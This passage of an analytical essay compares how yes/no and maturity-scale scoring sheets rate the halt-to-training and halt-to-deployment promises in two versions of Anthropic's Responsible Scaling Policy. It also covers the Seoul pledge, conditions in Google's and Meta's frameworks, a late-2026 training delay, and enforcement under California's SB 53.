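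The promise also covers fewer dangers than before. "Highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automating AI research. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. So the appendix contains no promise to halt if a model crosses only a weapons threshold. For weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones, but in the May 2025 policy it also specified what it would stop doing if it couldn't provide them.

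| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Where a fair scorer could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk thresholds | 1 | 1 | The full safeguards in version 3.4 are recommendations to the industry, so a strict scorer might want a threshold that binds Anthropic |
| 2. Halt to deployment | 1 | 1 | In version 3.4 the promise can end when Anthropic's lead does |
| 3. Halt to development | 1 | 1 | As for deployment |
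| 4. Competitors | 1 | 0 | The footnote in version 2.2 |
| 5. Decision-maker | 1 | 1 | In both versions the chief executive is one of the two people who decide |
| **Yes/no total** | **5 of 5** | **4 of 5** | |
| **Level on the maturity scale** | **3** | **2** | Version 2.2 could get 2 or 4, and version 3.4 could get 1 |

The case for level 1 is that Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are safe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, goes further and calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because the company can change it at any time. But Anthropic could change version 2.2 too, so that argument would count against both versions. Level 2 seems fairer, because "we will delay" is a firm promise when it applies.

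### When the change disappears from the score

The footnote mostly determines whether a yes/no scorer notices the rewrite. The table shows the totals under four readings, each applied consistently to both versions.

| Does the footnote make the old promise depend on competitors? | Does a halt that depends on competitors pass tests 2 and 3? | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 5 | 4 |
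| No | No | 5 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 |

One version has a footnote that reserves a right to lower safeguards, while the other makes every promise to delay conditional on competitors. Despite this difference, a scorer who counts the footnote as a condition gives both versions the same total. A scorer who leaves out the test on competitors also gives them the same total, because both pass the other four tests.

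The maturity scale handles the footnote better, because a scorer can treat it as one of the "important gaps" at level 3. But a scorer who considers the footnote a full condition would put both versions at level 2. The scale also doesn't show what changed. A drop from 3 to 2 could mean that a company had added a condition about competitors or stopped promising to halt training. The yes/no sheet identifies the change, because the lost point is next to the word "competitors".

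A scorer using either sheet would miss that the promise once covered weapons and AI research and now covers only AI research. On the first sheet, tests 2 and 3 require only one situation in which the company will halt. On the second, the competitor condition puts the new promise at level 2 no matter how many dangers it covers. Adding a sixth test could fix the first sheet, but fixing the second would require rewriting the level descriptions.

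The score also doesn't reflect one improvement. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, about a decision to proceed. Under version 3.4, the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's contribution to risk relatively small. This requirement is a check on reasoning that could weaken the promise, but Anthropic gets 1 for the decision-maker under both versions.

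### Conditions at Google and Meta

The disclaimers in Google's and Meta's earlier frameworks show how much a score can depend on which conditions the scorer asks about. Google's use of its protocols could depend on what other organisations did, and Meta's protection against theft could depend on what was commercially practicable. Both passages concern safeguards, and both companies have since updated their frameworks, so the passages can't be used to score either company's current halt promise, but they do show how the sheets treat the two types of condition.

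A company that attached Google's condition to a promise to halt would fail the test on competitors, but one that attached Meta's would pass all five tests, because none of them covers cost. Yet a promise to halt only when commercially practicable may be worth less than one that depends on competitors, since halting work on a valuable model is almost always expensive. On the maturity scale, either condition would keep the company at level 2, but only because the level description mentions cost.

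Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A yes/no indicator for whether a framework promises a halt would separate the companies that had dropped the promise from those that kept some version of it, but it would miss the weakening. METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting development has the same limit, because it records whether conditions exist, not how easily a company can escape them.

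### Anthropic's reasons

When it published the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it.

The first reason is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly. The third is that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers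 as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but says it chose not to because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A scorer should give the company some credit for that candour, although neither scoring sheet has a place for it. Easy definitions would have kept the score of 5 out of 5 and might even have raised the maturity level from 3 to 4 by filling the gap in ASL-4.

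Some of the reasons are stronger than others. Ambiguous thresholds make it hard to persuade other people, but under version 2.2 Anthropic already dealt with ambiguity about its own models by assuming the worst. The third reason is the hardest to reconcile with the Seoul pledge. The companies promised to halt if they couldn't apply adequate mitigations, which includes cases where adequate safeguards are impossible to provide.

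Anthropic's better argument is that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may well be right, and it describes the usual difficulty with asking one competitor to act alone. But sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge together, which was one way to reduce that difficulty, and they didn't make it conditional on each other's conduct.

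The Seoul text allows publicly explained changes, but whether that includes making the halt itself conditional is open to dispute. A scorer doesn't have to settle this. The test is whether the promise depends on competitors, and Anthropic's now does, so a scorer can take away the point even if they find Anthropic's argument persuasive.

### A delay that no promise required

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model anyway. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced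 models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

This doesn't change the score on either sheet, since both concern what the framework promises. Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and here it did. That is some evidence against Anthropic being less willing to stop than before, which a reader might have expected from the drop from 5 to 4, or from 3 to 2, alone.

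The six-week delay is weak evidence about the case the Seoul pledge addresses, because Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time. Amodei called six weeks substantial, given that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and WPXI quotes him as considering a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He called for rules to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Those rules would be close to the Seoul pledge, except that a government would enforce them on every company.

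### What a court would need to know

California's SB 53 already makes some of these texts legally enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million. To impose a fine, a court has to decide whether the company did what its framework required, and the answer has to be yes or no, at least for each alleged violation.

A graded score such as Level 2 describes how strong a promise is. It doesn't show whether the company kept the promise, because a company can keep or break a promise of any strength. An average over many criteria is even less useful, because it doesn't identify which sentence the company allegedly broke or what the company did on a given date.

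Conversely, a finding that a company has complied reveals little about what it promised. Suppose a company's model has crossed a risk threshold, the required safeguards aren't ready, and a competitor has just caught up. The company keeps training the model and selling access to it. The wordings below are invented.

| Wording in the framework | Level | Has the company broken its framework? |
|---|---|---|
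| "We will halt training and deployment until the safeguards are ready" | 3 | Yes |
| "We will halt training and deployment while we have a significant lead" | 2 | Probably not |
| "We may halt training or deployment" | 1 | No |
| No mention of halting | 0 | No |

The conduct is the same in every row, but only the company with the strongest promise is in breach, so a ranking by violations would put it last. The second row is the hardest to judge because a court would need evidence about the competitor's models. If the wording depended on whether the company *believed* it had a lead, as Anthropic's does, the court would need evidence about that belief too.

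Yes/no findings also treat small and large failures alike. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk, but on a literal reading it was a breach, just as training a model without the required safeguards would be. A court could impose a smaller fine for the lesser breach, since $1 million is a maximum. In response, Anthropic extended the limit to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The same delay would comply with the new policy, so the weaker commitment improved the company's chances of a clean record.

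Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If a court accepted that division, it would probably not have to enforce a promise to halt that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, whatever the promise's score.
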